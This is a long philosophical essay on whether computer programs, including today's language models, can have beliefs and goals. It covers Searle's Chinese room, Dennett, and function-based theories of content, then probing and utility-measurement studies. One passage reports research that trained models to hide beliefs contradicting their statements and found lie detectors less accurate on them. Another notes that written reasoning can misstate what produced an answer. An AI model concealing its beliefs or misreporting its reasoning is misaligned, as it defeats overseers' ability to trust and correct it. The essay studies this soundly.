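According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was replying to researchers at Yale who claimed their programs understood simple stories. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him strings of characters, which, unknown to him, are questions. He finds the same shapes in the rulebook, follows its instructions and passes out other strings, which are good answers. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle says he would not even know which word meant "hamburger". He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese just by running the program.

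In 1984 he set out the general argument as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They say what to do with symbols on the basis of their shape.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Philosophers call the rules about shape *syntax* and the meanings *semantics*. The story of the room supports step 3. Searle is arguing against *computationalism*, the theory that having a mind, or states with content, consists in running the right program.

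Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, points out that Searle's premises count only against the claim that thinking *is* running a program, not against the claim that computers can think. A computer might think because of something else about it, such as how it is connected to the world. Searle adds that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Hauser warns against inferring from this that today's computers can't think because they are less powerful than brains. Dynamite is less powerful than an atomic bomb, but it can still kill people.

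Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with one about baking: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. His point was that a running program, unlike one that is only written down, is a physical process with effects. But a recipe works because flour and butter have the right properties. If a running program has thoughts because of the properties of the machine or its surroundings, then the program alone is not enough for thought.

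### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle's critics often reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Other critics accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and suggest putting it in a robot with cameras and arms. It could then learn about hamburgers as children do, by seeing and handling them. Searle answers that a camera would only supply more symbols. If a ticker tape in the room printed the camera's output as digits, the man would have more work to do but would still not know what the characters meant.

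This second answer is weaker, because the digits could be about something even if the man doesn't know where they come from. A photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of him even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows somebody else. Jerry Fodor accepted in 1980 that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs, but thought that a computer could have them if the world affected it in the right way. So accepting the robot reply means giving up computationalism, but it leaves open whether a computer can have beliefs.

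### Wakefield's defence of Searle, and his objection

Wakefield first defends Searle's argument against three critics. Ned Block says that if Searle memorised the rulebook, his head would contain two minds, as in multiple personality, one understanding only English and the other only Chinese. Fodor, in a later paper, says a man who reads the symbols and decides to obey the rules is the wrong kind of link between one symbol and the next, so the room doesn't run the program. Hauser says the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it.

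Wakefield thinks Searle's argument survives all three replies. Fodor's reply is awkward for computationalists, who usually hold that it doesn't matter what carries out the steps. Hauser's is hard to believe because unconscious understanding should have some visible effect, and the man can't even use the Chinese word for a hamburger to get one. Block's is harder to dismiss. Block doesn't have to prove that there is a second mind, because Searle is the one claiming that nobody in the room understands Chinese, and Searle can't establish that by reporting what he himself understands.

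But Wakefield thinks that a fourth reply, which he calls essentialist, does refute the argument as Searle presents it. The reply is that computationalism is a scientific theory about the essential nature of content, not a description of how we ordinarily use words such as "understand". Scientists judge such a theory by how much it explains, so it may overrule our intuitions about odd cases. For example, someone who had only seen liquid water might find it obvious that steam isn't water. A chemist who has discovered that water is H₂O would correct him rather than take his intuition as evidence against the theory.

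Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of electromagnetic waves, but the waves from the magnet are far outside the range people can see. If content is computation, the system in the Chinese room might have thoughts about hamburgers, however absurd that seems. Anyone who insists that it obviously doesn't is assuming that computationalism is false.

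The reply doesn't show that computationalism is true. Chemists could correct people about steam because the theory of H₂O had already explained much about ordinary water. Computationalists would need to explain the content of ordinary thoughts as successfully before they could ask anyone to accept what their theory implies about the room.

### The argument rebuilt

Wakefield then argues that they can't succeed in this way, because computational facts leave content *indeterminate*. Content is determinate if there is a fact about which of several rival interpretations is correct. We ordinarily distinguish between thinking about hamburgers and merely moving symbols that other people use for hamburgers. Wakefield argues that the computational facts about a system, meaning which symbols it has and which steps it takes, fit either description. If thoughts have determinate content, content must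 consist in something more than those facts.

The rebuilt argument requires only that the two descriptions differ. Any theory of content has to explain that difference, just as a theory of water has to distinguish water from petrol, even if it also implies that steam is water. Because the argument doesn't require us to judge whether the man in the room understands Chinese, the essentialist can't dismiss it as an appeal to intuition about an odd case.

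A computationalist could respond that a symbol gets its content from its links to other symbols. A symbol might mean "kiwi" because it is linked to symbols that mean "bird" and "flightless". But those symbols need content too. If their content comes only from further links, the whole network is like a large diagram with no labels. A diagram in which one dot is connected to three others could show a mother and her children or a manager and her staff. More dots would rule out some interpretations, but we still couldn't tell that the diagram was about people at all.

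A computationalist could also deny that mental states have content. *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind* points out that, on computational theories, content plays no part in producing behaviour, since the rules operate only on form. Adding content to the causes of behaviour therefore seems unnecessary. Denying content would avoid Wakefield's objection. But the loan officer's belief about the applicant's debts would then have no content either, so it couldn't explain her decision in the ordinary way.

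### One unit, two readings

The unit in the bank's network that combines missed repayments and debt, by computing 2*m* + *d* − 5, outputs 1 for the woman who asked for a loan. Someone trying to state the network's beliefs might say this output means "likely to default", while someone else might say it means "resembles the people we used to refuse". The bank's officers generally refused people with missed repayments and heavy debts, and such people often defaulted, so the output tends to rise with both the likelihood of default and the resemblance to people the bank refused.

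Which reading is correct matters to the applicant, because the bank has a reason to refuse her if she is likely to default, but her resemblance to people it refused in the past is a reason only if it was right to refuse them.

We can't settle which reading is right by finding a case where the output would be correct on one and mistaken on the other. Suppose that a computer failure at another bank caused some of its customers to miss two repayments. These customers are as reliable as anyone else, but the loan officers didn't know about the failure and always refused them. When one of them applies with debts of £20,000, the unit outputs 1. This output is correct if it means "resembles past refusals" and mistaken if it means "likely to default". Since systems can make mistakes, the case doesn't rule out the second reading. We can describe any output of the unit either as getting one thing right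 or as getting another thing wrong.

Adding the rest of the network doesn't settle what the unit's output means. The final output is a number between 0 and 1, and the code doesn't determine whether it is a probability of default or a degree of resemblance. Wakefield asks about a third possibility, that the unit's output is only a number that later units use and isn't about anything. The network would perform the same multiplications and additions in that case too.

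Several facts outside the program might decide between the readings. The bank's managers call the output a default score and use it as one. Clerks enter a number for missed repayments because of what happened in a borrower's account. A training program adjusted the weights to fit a record of who had repaid. If only the managers' interpretation matters, the network has *derived intentionality*. Its states are about borrowers because people use them to convey something, as they use ink on a page. Searle thinks that computers have only this kind, while people's thoughts have *original intentionality*, which doesn't depend on an interpreter.

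### Dennett's coin machine

Wakefield admits that his premise about determinate content is arguable. Dennett rejects the premise, for people as well as machines. In a 1987 essay, he describes a drinks machine, built in the United States, with a device for recognising quarters, which he calls a *two-bitser* because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and the customer can then choose a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight does the same. We would call that a mistake, because the device's job is to detect quarters.

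Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight as a US quarter. Panamanian coins now put the device into state Q. At first we might say that it is mistaking them for quarters. But if the new owners chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them becomes its function, and a US quarter that puts it into state Q would be the mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett concludes that what state Q means depends on what the device is for. There may be no answer to what Q *really* meant on the day the machine arrived, before anyone had settled on its new use.

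Searle could accept all of this, since he thinks machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett therefore argues that human intentionality is derived too. He imagines someone who wants to be frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect his capsule. Because the builder can't foresee what will happen, he designs the robot to find energy, make plans and deal with other robots by itself. Searle would say that the robot's states are about fuel or danger only in a derived sense, because they depend on the builder's purposes. But according to Richard Dawkins, living things are survival machines for their genes. Natural selection designed our brains to keep us alive long enough to reproduce, so Dennett says that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too. He concludes that if the history of selection doesn't determine which of two interpretations of a person's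 thought is correct, no deeper fact does.

One objection is that derived intentionality has to come from something. A page of ink is about borrowers because a reader takes it to be, and the reader's thoughts must already be about something. Dennett answers that our intentionality derives from natural selection, which has no thoughts. It "designs" a kidney only in the sense that animals with better kidneys have left more descendants. This stops the regress, but it makes "derived" rather misleading, because our intentionality would then depend on evolutionary history and not on anyone's interpretation.

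Searle gave a different defence of determinacy in 1987. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that everything a speaker does is compatible with more than one translation of his words. When he points and says "rabbit", he could be referring to rabbits or to attached parts of rabbits. Searle replied that each of us knows from our own case which we mean, so something must be wrong with a theory that denies the difference. This is persuasive, but when a person reports that she means rabbits and not their parts, Quine could translate her report in several ways too.

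The loan case needs a less demanding kind of determinacy. If we tell the loan officer about the computer failure, she can say that these customers are likely to repay *and* that they resemble people she used to refuse. She has separate thoughts about the two matters and can change one without changing the other, whereas the unit has a single number. Even if Dennett is right that there is no fact about whether she is thinking of borrowers or attached parts of borrowers, her thoughts are determinate enough to distinguish default from past refusals, which is what the applicant cares about. We have no similar evidence that the network distinguishes them.

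Wakefield's premise is therefore plausible if it means only that people's thoughts are about this determinate. But then the officer's advantage seems to come partly from having more states and more links between them, which a larger program could also have.

### What training adds

Many philosophers think that a mental state's history determines its content by giving the state a *function*. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Similarly, a state in an animal's brain might be about food because it helped earlier animals find food. These theories allow for mistaken states. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, and a brain state can have the function of indicating food even when there isn't any.

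Fred Dretske extended the idea to learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Eating the pellets is rewarding, so learning connects this state to pecking, *because* the state occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, the state has come to represent red pellets, and it causes the bird to peck because of what it represents.

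A network's training seems to fit this description. Butlin applies it to AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity correlates with images of pandas and causes the output "panda". The training program kept the weights that produce this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas. Butlin argues more generally that learning from feedback can give the parts of a system functions, as natural selection does, because in both cases feedback from the environment determines which features persist. However, he is writing about agency, not representation, and having a function is not enough for having content. The heart has a function, for example, but its state when it contracts isn't *about* blood.

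If function does fix content, we can choose between the two readings of the unit. The training program kept the unit's weights because they helped to match the record of who had repaid, and past refusals played no part. So the unit's function concerns default, and it misrepresents the customers who missed repayments because of the computer failure.

Suppose another bank had trained its network to copy its loan officers' decisions and had by chance ended up with exactly the same weights. The same unit would have the function of indicating resemblance to past refusals. As with the two-bitser, the two networks would do the same calculations and give the same scores, so an engineer would have to check the training files to learn what the unit meant. Wakefield can welcome this result, because it makes content depend on something besides computation. But it also shows how a computer might have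 content even if his argument is sound.

### Functions without goals

Butlin proposes that a system has goals, and is an agent, only if it has learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to, so having a function is not enough. AlexNet hasn't learned to do this, because in supervised learning a network's answer has no effect on which example comes next, and the network therefore can't learn to give one answer now to get a better opportunity later. The bank's network was also trained by supervised learning, so on Butlin's account it has no goals either.

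Reinforcement learning is different. Butlin's main example is a network that learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. It estimates a value Q(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and after each action it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

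Suppose a simple agent learns in this way to collect payslips. It must first ask the applicant for her employer's address, which brings no reward, and then write to the employer, which brings a reward of 1. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update changes an estimate by half the error. The first time the agent gets a payslip, the error for writing to the employer is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its value rises to 0.5. The next time the agent asks for the address, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of asking rises to 0.225. The agent has begun to ask for addresses because asking lets it write to the employer.

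Butlin holds that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. If developers also rewarded the bank's payslip agent for completing tasks over several steps, it would seem to meet his conditions for agency.

Engineers could record everything that a reinforcement-learning system does and train a second network, by supervised learning, to do the same. The two would behave identically, but Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because only its own learning was sensitive to what its actions led to. Both would get the same score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what the copy will do, but it does matter for explaining why. The copy asks for addresses because it was trained to imitate a system that had learned to ask for them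 because doing so was useful.

### How finely training can fix content

The history of training rules out "resembles past refusals", but it leaves many other interpretations possible. The standard example in discussions of natural selection is the frog, which snaps at any small dark thing that moves, including a lead pellet. The state that makes it snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so a frog that detected any one of these would have done as well as a frog that detected another.

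The meaning of the network's unit is similarly ambiguous. It could mean "likely to default", or just "has missed repayments and heavy debt". The unit responds to the debts and missed repayments, and it is useful for predicting default. The training program kept its weights because the two were correlated, so both belong in the explanation. The same problem arises for the network that classified animals as wolves or huskies by the snow in the picture. We can say it had a state that meant "snow" and used snow as evidence of a wolf, or that it had a state that meant "wolf" and was wrong whenever a husky stood in the snow.

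Defaulting is also different from being *recorded* as having defaulted. Suppose the bank's clerks wrongly listed as defaulters all the borrowers who had repaid through a debt charity. The training program compared scores with these records, so training would have favored a network that gave such people high scores over one that judged them correctly. The bank, however, wanted to predict repayment, and Butlin notes that learning methods themselves have functions, which can come from their designers. It isn't obvious whether the bank's purpose or the training program's feedback should decide what the unit means. If the bank's purpose decides, the unit's content depends partly on what people want from it, as Searle thinks.

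More data can rule out some readings. If the files had included enough reliable people who had missed repayments, a network that responded to missed repayments alone would have done badly, and training would have changed it. But two properties that coincide in every training file produce the same feedback, so feedback alone can't favour one of them. We can sometimes choose between them by asking which one caused the labels, which is how we ruled out past refusals. This helps less with default and recorded default, because defaulting usually causes the record.

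People's learning histories leave gaps too, but the loan officer can close some of them. If she discovers the clerks' mistake, she can decide that she cares about repayment rather than the records, and check the old accounts. The network can't do this because its weights are fixed and it receives only the form.

### Whether there is a fact about what a system computes

Wakefield accepts that there are facts about which program a system runs, but denies that these facts determine its content. In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation itself is *observer-relative*, because a physical object goes through many states and somebody has to decide which states count as which symbols. He said that, under a suitable interpretation, the molecules in a wall are running an old word processor.

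Bishop uses a similar idea in an argument about consciousness that he calls "dancing with pixies", which builds on a proof by Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer becomes conscious by running a certain program. On any run with a fixed input, the computer goes through a fixed series of states. A stone also goes through a series of states as its temperature and the positions of its atoms change. We can pair the stone's first state with the computer's first, its second with the computer's second, and so on. Under this interpretation, the stone runs the program, so it should be conscious too. Since we could do the same for any program and any object, there would be conscious minds, the "pixies", everywhere. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that running a program can't produce consciousness.

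A parallel argument about belief would be a stronger objection to the network than Wakefield's, because even "the network computes 2*m* + *d* − 5" would be true only relative to an interpretation. The two readings would then not be readings of any definite calculation.

The main objection, which Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland have all made, is that running a program takes more than going through a series of states. The system must also be one that *would have* gone through different states if the input had been different. The bank's network would have given the woman a lower score if she had missed no repayments, but the stone would have warmed up and cooled down in the same way whatever was on her form. The stone's states match the computer's only because somebody paired them afterwards, already knowing what the computer's states were.

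*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) offers a different objection to arguments of this kind, using the example of a waterfall. To use a waterfall to play chess, we would need a way to translate the movements of the water into chess moves. Finding the right translation would be as hard as working out the moves without the waterfall, so all the computation needed to play chess would be in the translation.

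Bishop has replied to the objection about different inputs with the example of a conscious robot. If we remove, one at a time, the parts of its program that it doesn't use on a particular run, it still goes through exactly the same states. Bishop argues that it would be strange if its consciousness faded as we removed parts that did nothing on that run. Whatever its merits for consciousness, this reply is much less convincing for belief. If a loan officer would have refused the woman whatever was in her file, we would doubt that the officer refused because she believed the woman had missed two repayments, even if the officer had read every page.

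## Evidence for beliefs and goals in language models

If the arguments of Penrose, Dreyfus and Wakefield don't rule out beliefs in every program, we have to examine particular systems to find out which ones have them. Language models are good candidates, because they can discuss almost anything and researchers can record what happens inside many of them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says this research should ideally produce a *thought log*, a list of a system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes as they change over time.

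### Logging a system's attitudes

A thought log for a chess program might list, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the bank's payslip agent might record that it wants the applicant's March payslip and believes that the payroll office has a copy. Chalmers would also like logs to show which attitudes led to which others. The bank would then have the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, drawn from the system's internal states rather than from a summary written afterwards.

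A log has to record more than which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude toward what it represents. For example, a lending model might believe that banks often refuse loans to members of a certain group, or it might have the goal of refusing them loans.

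Nobody can write such a log for a person, because we know too little about the brain. Researchers who have a language model's weights can read every number in its calculations and repeat a calculation with one number changed. However, they don't have a complete theory of which patterns of numbers amount to which attitudes. Most theories say that a state represents what it carries information about, what the system uses it to deal with, or some combination of the two. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither idea is enough alone. Information explains perception well but not abstract ideas such as democracy, and the way a system uses a state often fits several interpretations.

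He reviews four existing methods. In *causal tracing*, researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scramble the numbers that stand for the tower, so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original numbers in one place at a time to see where this brings back the answer. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to find a layer they could adjust so that the model answered "Rome". It also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that false belief would. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, although a person who really believed the tower was in Rome could have done so.

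The second method uses a *probe*, a small separate program trained to read some fact from a model's internal activity. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read from its activity which squares held black tiles and which held white. When they changed the activity to represent a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. On the representational account, this is strong evidence of belief, because the activity carries information about the board and affects the moves accordingly. But the network was trained only on Othello, and the researchers needed the real position of every tile to train the probes.

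A third method, the *sparse auto-encoder*, finds features without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers who applied one with 34 million features to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activity, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half the features seemed to have a clear meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them. Most of them resemble concepts, so we might see that *Australia* and *hot* are both active without knowing whether the model takes Australia to be hot. Feng and colleagues have partly solved this problem for very simple descriptions. They use probes to detect names and countries in a model's activity and match each name to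 its country, which lets them read, for example, that Greg lives in Italy.

The fourth method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is already in sentences, but it may misstate or leave out what produced the answer. None of the four methods yet gives a general way to find a model's goals.

Some philosophers would object that a program can't have beliefs because it isn't conscious or doesn't understand anything. Chalmers proposes to avoid this dispute by logging *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of raising it to 70. So a successful log wouldn't by itself show that a language model has beliefs in the way the loan officer does.

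### How a probe reads truth

Researchers have also used probes to look for a more general state that marks a statement as true or false, whatever its subject. They collect thousands of simple statements, label each one true or false, and run them through a language model. At every layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each word or fragment of a word. The list for the end of a statement can contain information about the whole statement, so the researchers train the probe to predict the label from that list alone.

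Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard kind of probe:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*))

Here *h* is the list of numbers for one statement, minus the average list for the training statements. The probe learns *w*, a list with one weight for each number in *h*, and *w*·*h* is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The output *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Researchers call *w* a *truth direction* because changing *h* in that direction raises *p*.

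In the main model that Poulis and colleagues studied, *h* contains 4,096 numbers. Suppose it had only two, and that the probe had learned the weights 2 and −1. If "Paris is in France" produced the numbers 1 and 0.5, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and *p* would be 0.82. If "Paris is in Japan" produced −1 and 0.5, the sum would be −2.5 and *p* would be 0.08.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements about several subjects, such as animals and inventions, and the probes did well when tested on a subject left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, and their probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts. When they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. They then trained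 new probes, adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53–60%.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have done even worse, with an accuracy of roughly 18%, because it would have been wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original. The probes had apparently learned to detect some feature that accompanied truth in the training statements but no longer did when the wording changed.

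A practical version of Wakefield's problem of rival interpretations affects probes. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is well established, and most such statements are also easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners. A probe with perfect accuracy might therefore be detecting one of these properties instead of truth.

### Four conditions for a belief

To deal with this, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

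*Accuracy* requires the beliefs we read from a model to be mostly true on subjects it should know about, since its true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. *Coherence* requires the beliefs to be consistent with each other. If the model believes that the applicant missed two repayments, it shouldn't also believe that she missed none, and rewording a statement shouldn't change whether we find that the model believes it. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading beliefs to work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and borrowers.

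The last condition, *use*, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. It recommends the umbrella. If we alter its internal activity so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, we have evidence that it was using that belief.

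Accuracy, coherence and use together come close to what the representational account requires. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is mainly for the researchers' convenience, since a model that kept track of truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. On the instrumental and real-patterns accounts, a system could have beliefs without meeting any condition on its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein chose to examine internal states because language models then did little more than produce text. That reason is weaker now than it was in 2024, because agents such as the bank's can send emails and search for records.

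### Later evidence from probes

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that early probes had failed on negated statements because of the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with the more capable Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

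This suggests that coherence improves as models do. However, Bao and colleagues counted any result better than chance as a success. They scored each probe by how often it gave a true statement a higher value of *p* than a false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, so a probe that scored 0.55 would have passed. A separate test gives good evidence that the probes detected a distinction between true and false statements that was already in the model. Probes for statements about animals scored 1 with the model's trained weights, but only between 0.50 and 0.58 when Bao and colleagues replaced those weights with random numbers.

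Other researchers designed a probe to handle negation, and *Truth is Universal* reports that it classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. The probe used two directions in the model's activity, one that keeps its meaning when a statement contains "not" and one whose meaning reverses.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the model and found that these two directions are a stage in a longer process. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", a probe separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probe ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, which suggests that it was detecting something about their wording. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. The model seems to process the wording first and represent whether the statement is true later, and the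 two directions are about equally strong in between.

Probes had more trouble detecting truth when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They could classify statements like this, and ones about arithmetic, only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts did much worse on them. Many statements about a loan applicant also require intermediate results. For example, a model has to count to judge whether she missed exactly two of her last six repayments, so a probe that works on simple facts might not detect what the model believes about her repayments.

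These results are evidence against uniformity, at least in the four models Poulis and colleagues tested. Those models had between 2 and 9 billion weights and were much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The models may still have had beliefs about the harder statements. People also have to count before they know whether such a statement is true, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a method could satisfy uniformity by using different layers for different kinds of statement.

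Poulis and colleagues also found that telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction. Perhaps the model doesn't evaluate the truth of every statement it processes unless asked to, much as people can proofread a page without considering whether it is true.

All these experiments test for truth and assume that the model knows what is true. To test for belief, we need cases where a model believes something false, or believes one thing and says another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When Cooney simply told models to lie, four lie detectors all worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two detectors that were probes and one based on the probabilities of the model's words were much less accurate.

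The fourth detector, which judges the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. But Cooney had chosen the 13 models partly because their beliefs could be read in that reasoning, which gave the detector an advantage. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support highly confident claims about what a model believes.

Evidence about whether models use these representations is also limited. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested this by altering the activity that seemed to represent truth while a model judged whether statements were true. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that if a model systematically gives worse answers after such changes, it was probably using that activity to represent truth. But a belief should affect more than the answers to true-or-false questions. The officer's belief about the missed repayments affects whether she approves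 the loan, what she tells a colleague and whether she telephones the applicant. Nobody yet has a general test for whether a model uses a belief in all these ways, so the evidence for beliefs on the representational account is incomplete.

### Choices that fit a ranking

To explain a decision, we also need to know what the decider wanted. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what language models want. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, and more than once, to find how often a model chose each outcome.

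They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number from the standard bell curve is below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* with a probability of Φ(1), or about 84%. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted the averages and variances to match a model's choices and then checked how well they predicted its other choices. The predictions improved as models got larger.

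The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. Fewer than 1% did in the largest models. In larger models, the value placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes.

Two further tests bear more directly on goals. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued a situation more when it was likely to lead to a good result, as if it were a means to an end. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. In the second, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

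On the instrumental account, this is good evidence that the models have preferences, since assuming that they do leads to accurate predictions. The real-patterns account also supports attributing preferences, because 1,000 numbers (an average and a variance for each of 500 outcomes) summarise the choices across all 124,750 possible pairs. But there might be an equally short summary that doesn't mention wanting, such as "the model chooses whichever outcome people write about more favourably". Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and suggest that this is because developers train them on much the same text.

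They also trained probes to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and these probes too were more accurate in larger models. The activity therefore carries information about what the model will choose. To support the representational account, researchers would also have to show that the model uses this information when it chooses, as the Othello experiment did for information about the board.

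Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the model might deny this preference if asked directly. They assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* ln *N* + *b*, and estimated *a* and *b* from the model's choices. If *a* is the same for both countries and their values of *b* differ by 2.3*a*, one life in the country with the higher *b* is worth ten in the other. If the difference were 1.6*a*, one life would be worth five. A modest error in the estimated utilities can therefore change the exchange rate a great deal.

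*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable but their intensity doesn't, though the instability is noticeable only when the model is almost indifferent between its options. The study also found that models responded to the economic content of the options and not to irrelevant features, and it broadly supports treating models as agents with preferences we can measure. It therefore gives us more reason to trust a model's ranking of two outcomes than a precise rate of exchange between them.

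### Stated preferences and actual choices

The more basic objection to questionnaires is that their choices are hypothetical, so a model that says it prefers a parrot never gets one. People's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points to evidence that the same is true of language models. According to the paper, researchers have therefore begun to study what models choose in detailed scenarios instead of relying on surveys. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, varies the wording or context of a choice, such as one between two medical treatments, to test whether a model still follows its stated preference.

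*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of seven recent models, first repeated the questionnaire method with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. So newer models also show the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in older ones. But the study concludes that these preferences don't reliably act as incentives when the models do other tasks. If the payslip agent says it prefers helping borrowers to helping banks, it won't necessarily work harder for borrowers.

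*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and made them carry out whichever task they chose, so their choices had consequences. The models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and all 20 had similar preferences among questions and among tasks from different occupations.

On the instrumental account, this is better evidence than a questionnaire, because we can use the preferences to predict what work a model will do. We would also expect these preferences if the models had learned from people's writing that creative work is more enjoyable. The preferences could still be real, since people also learn what to enjoy from other people. But a single choice between two tasks doesn't show that a model will *pursue* anything. We would learn more by watching whether it keeps working towards a result when it meets an obstacle.

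### Pursuing a goal over several steps

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, tries to separate these causes by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it is given.

Suppose the payslip agent finds the right address 90% of the time when that is its only task, and writes a suitable email 90% of the time when it already has the address. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it should do both about 81% of the time. If it does both only 50% of the time, a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. It may, for example, have stopped searching too early. MacDermott and colleagues' proposed measure of goal-directedness would also give this agent a low score, but wouldn't distinguish a lack of ability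 from a lack of effort.

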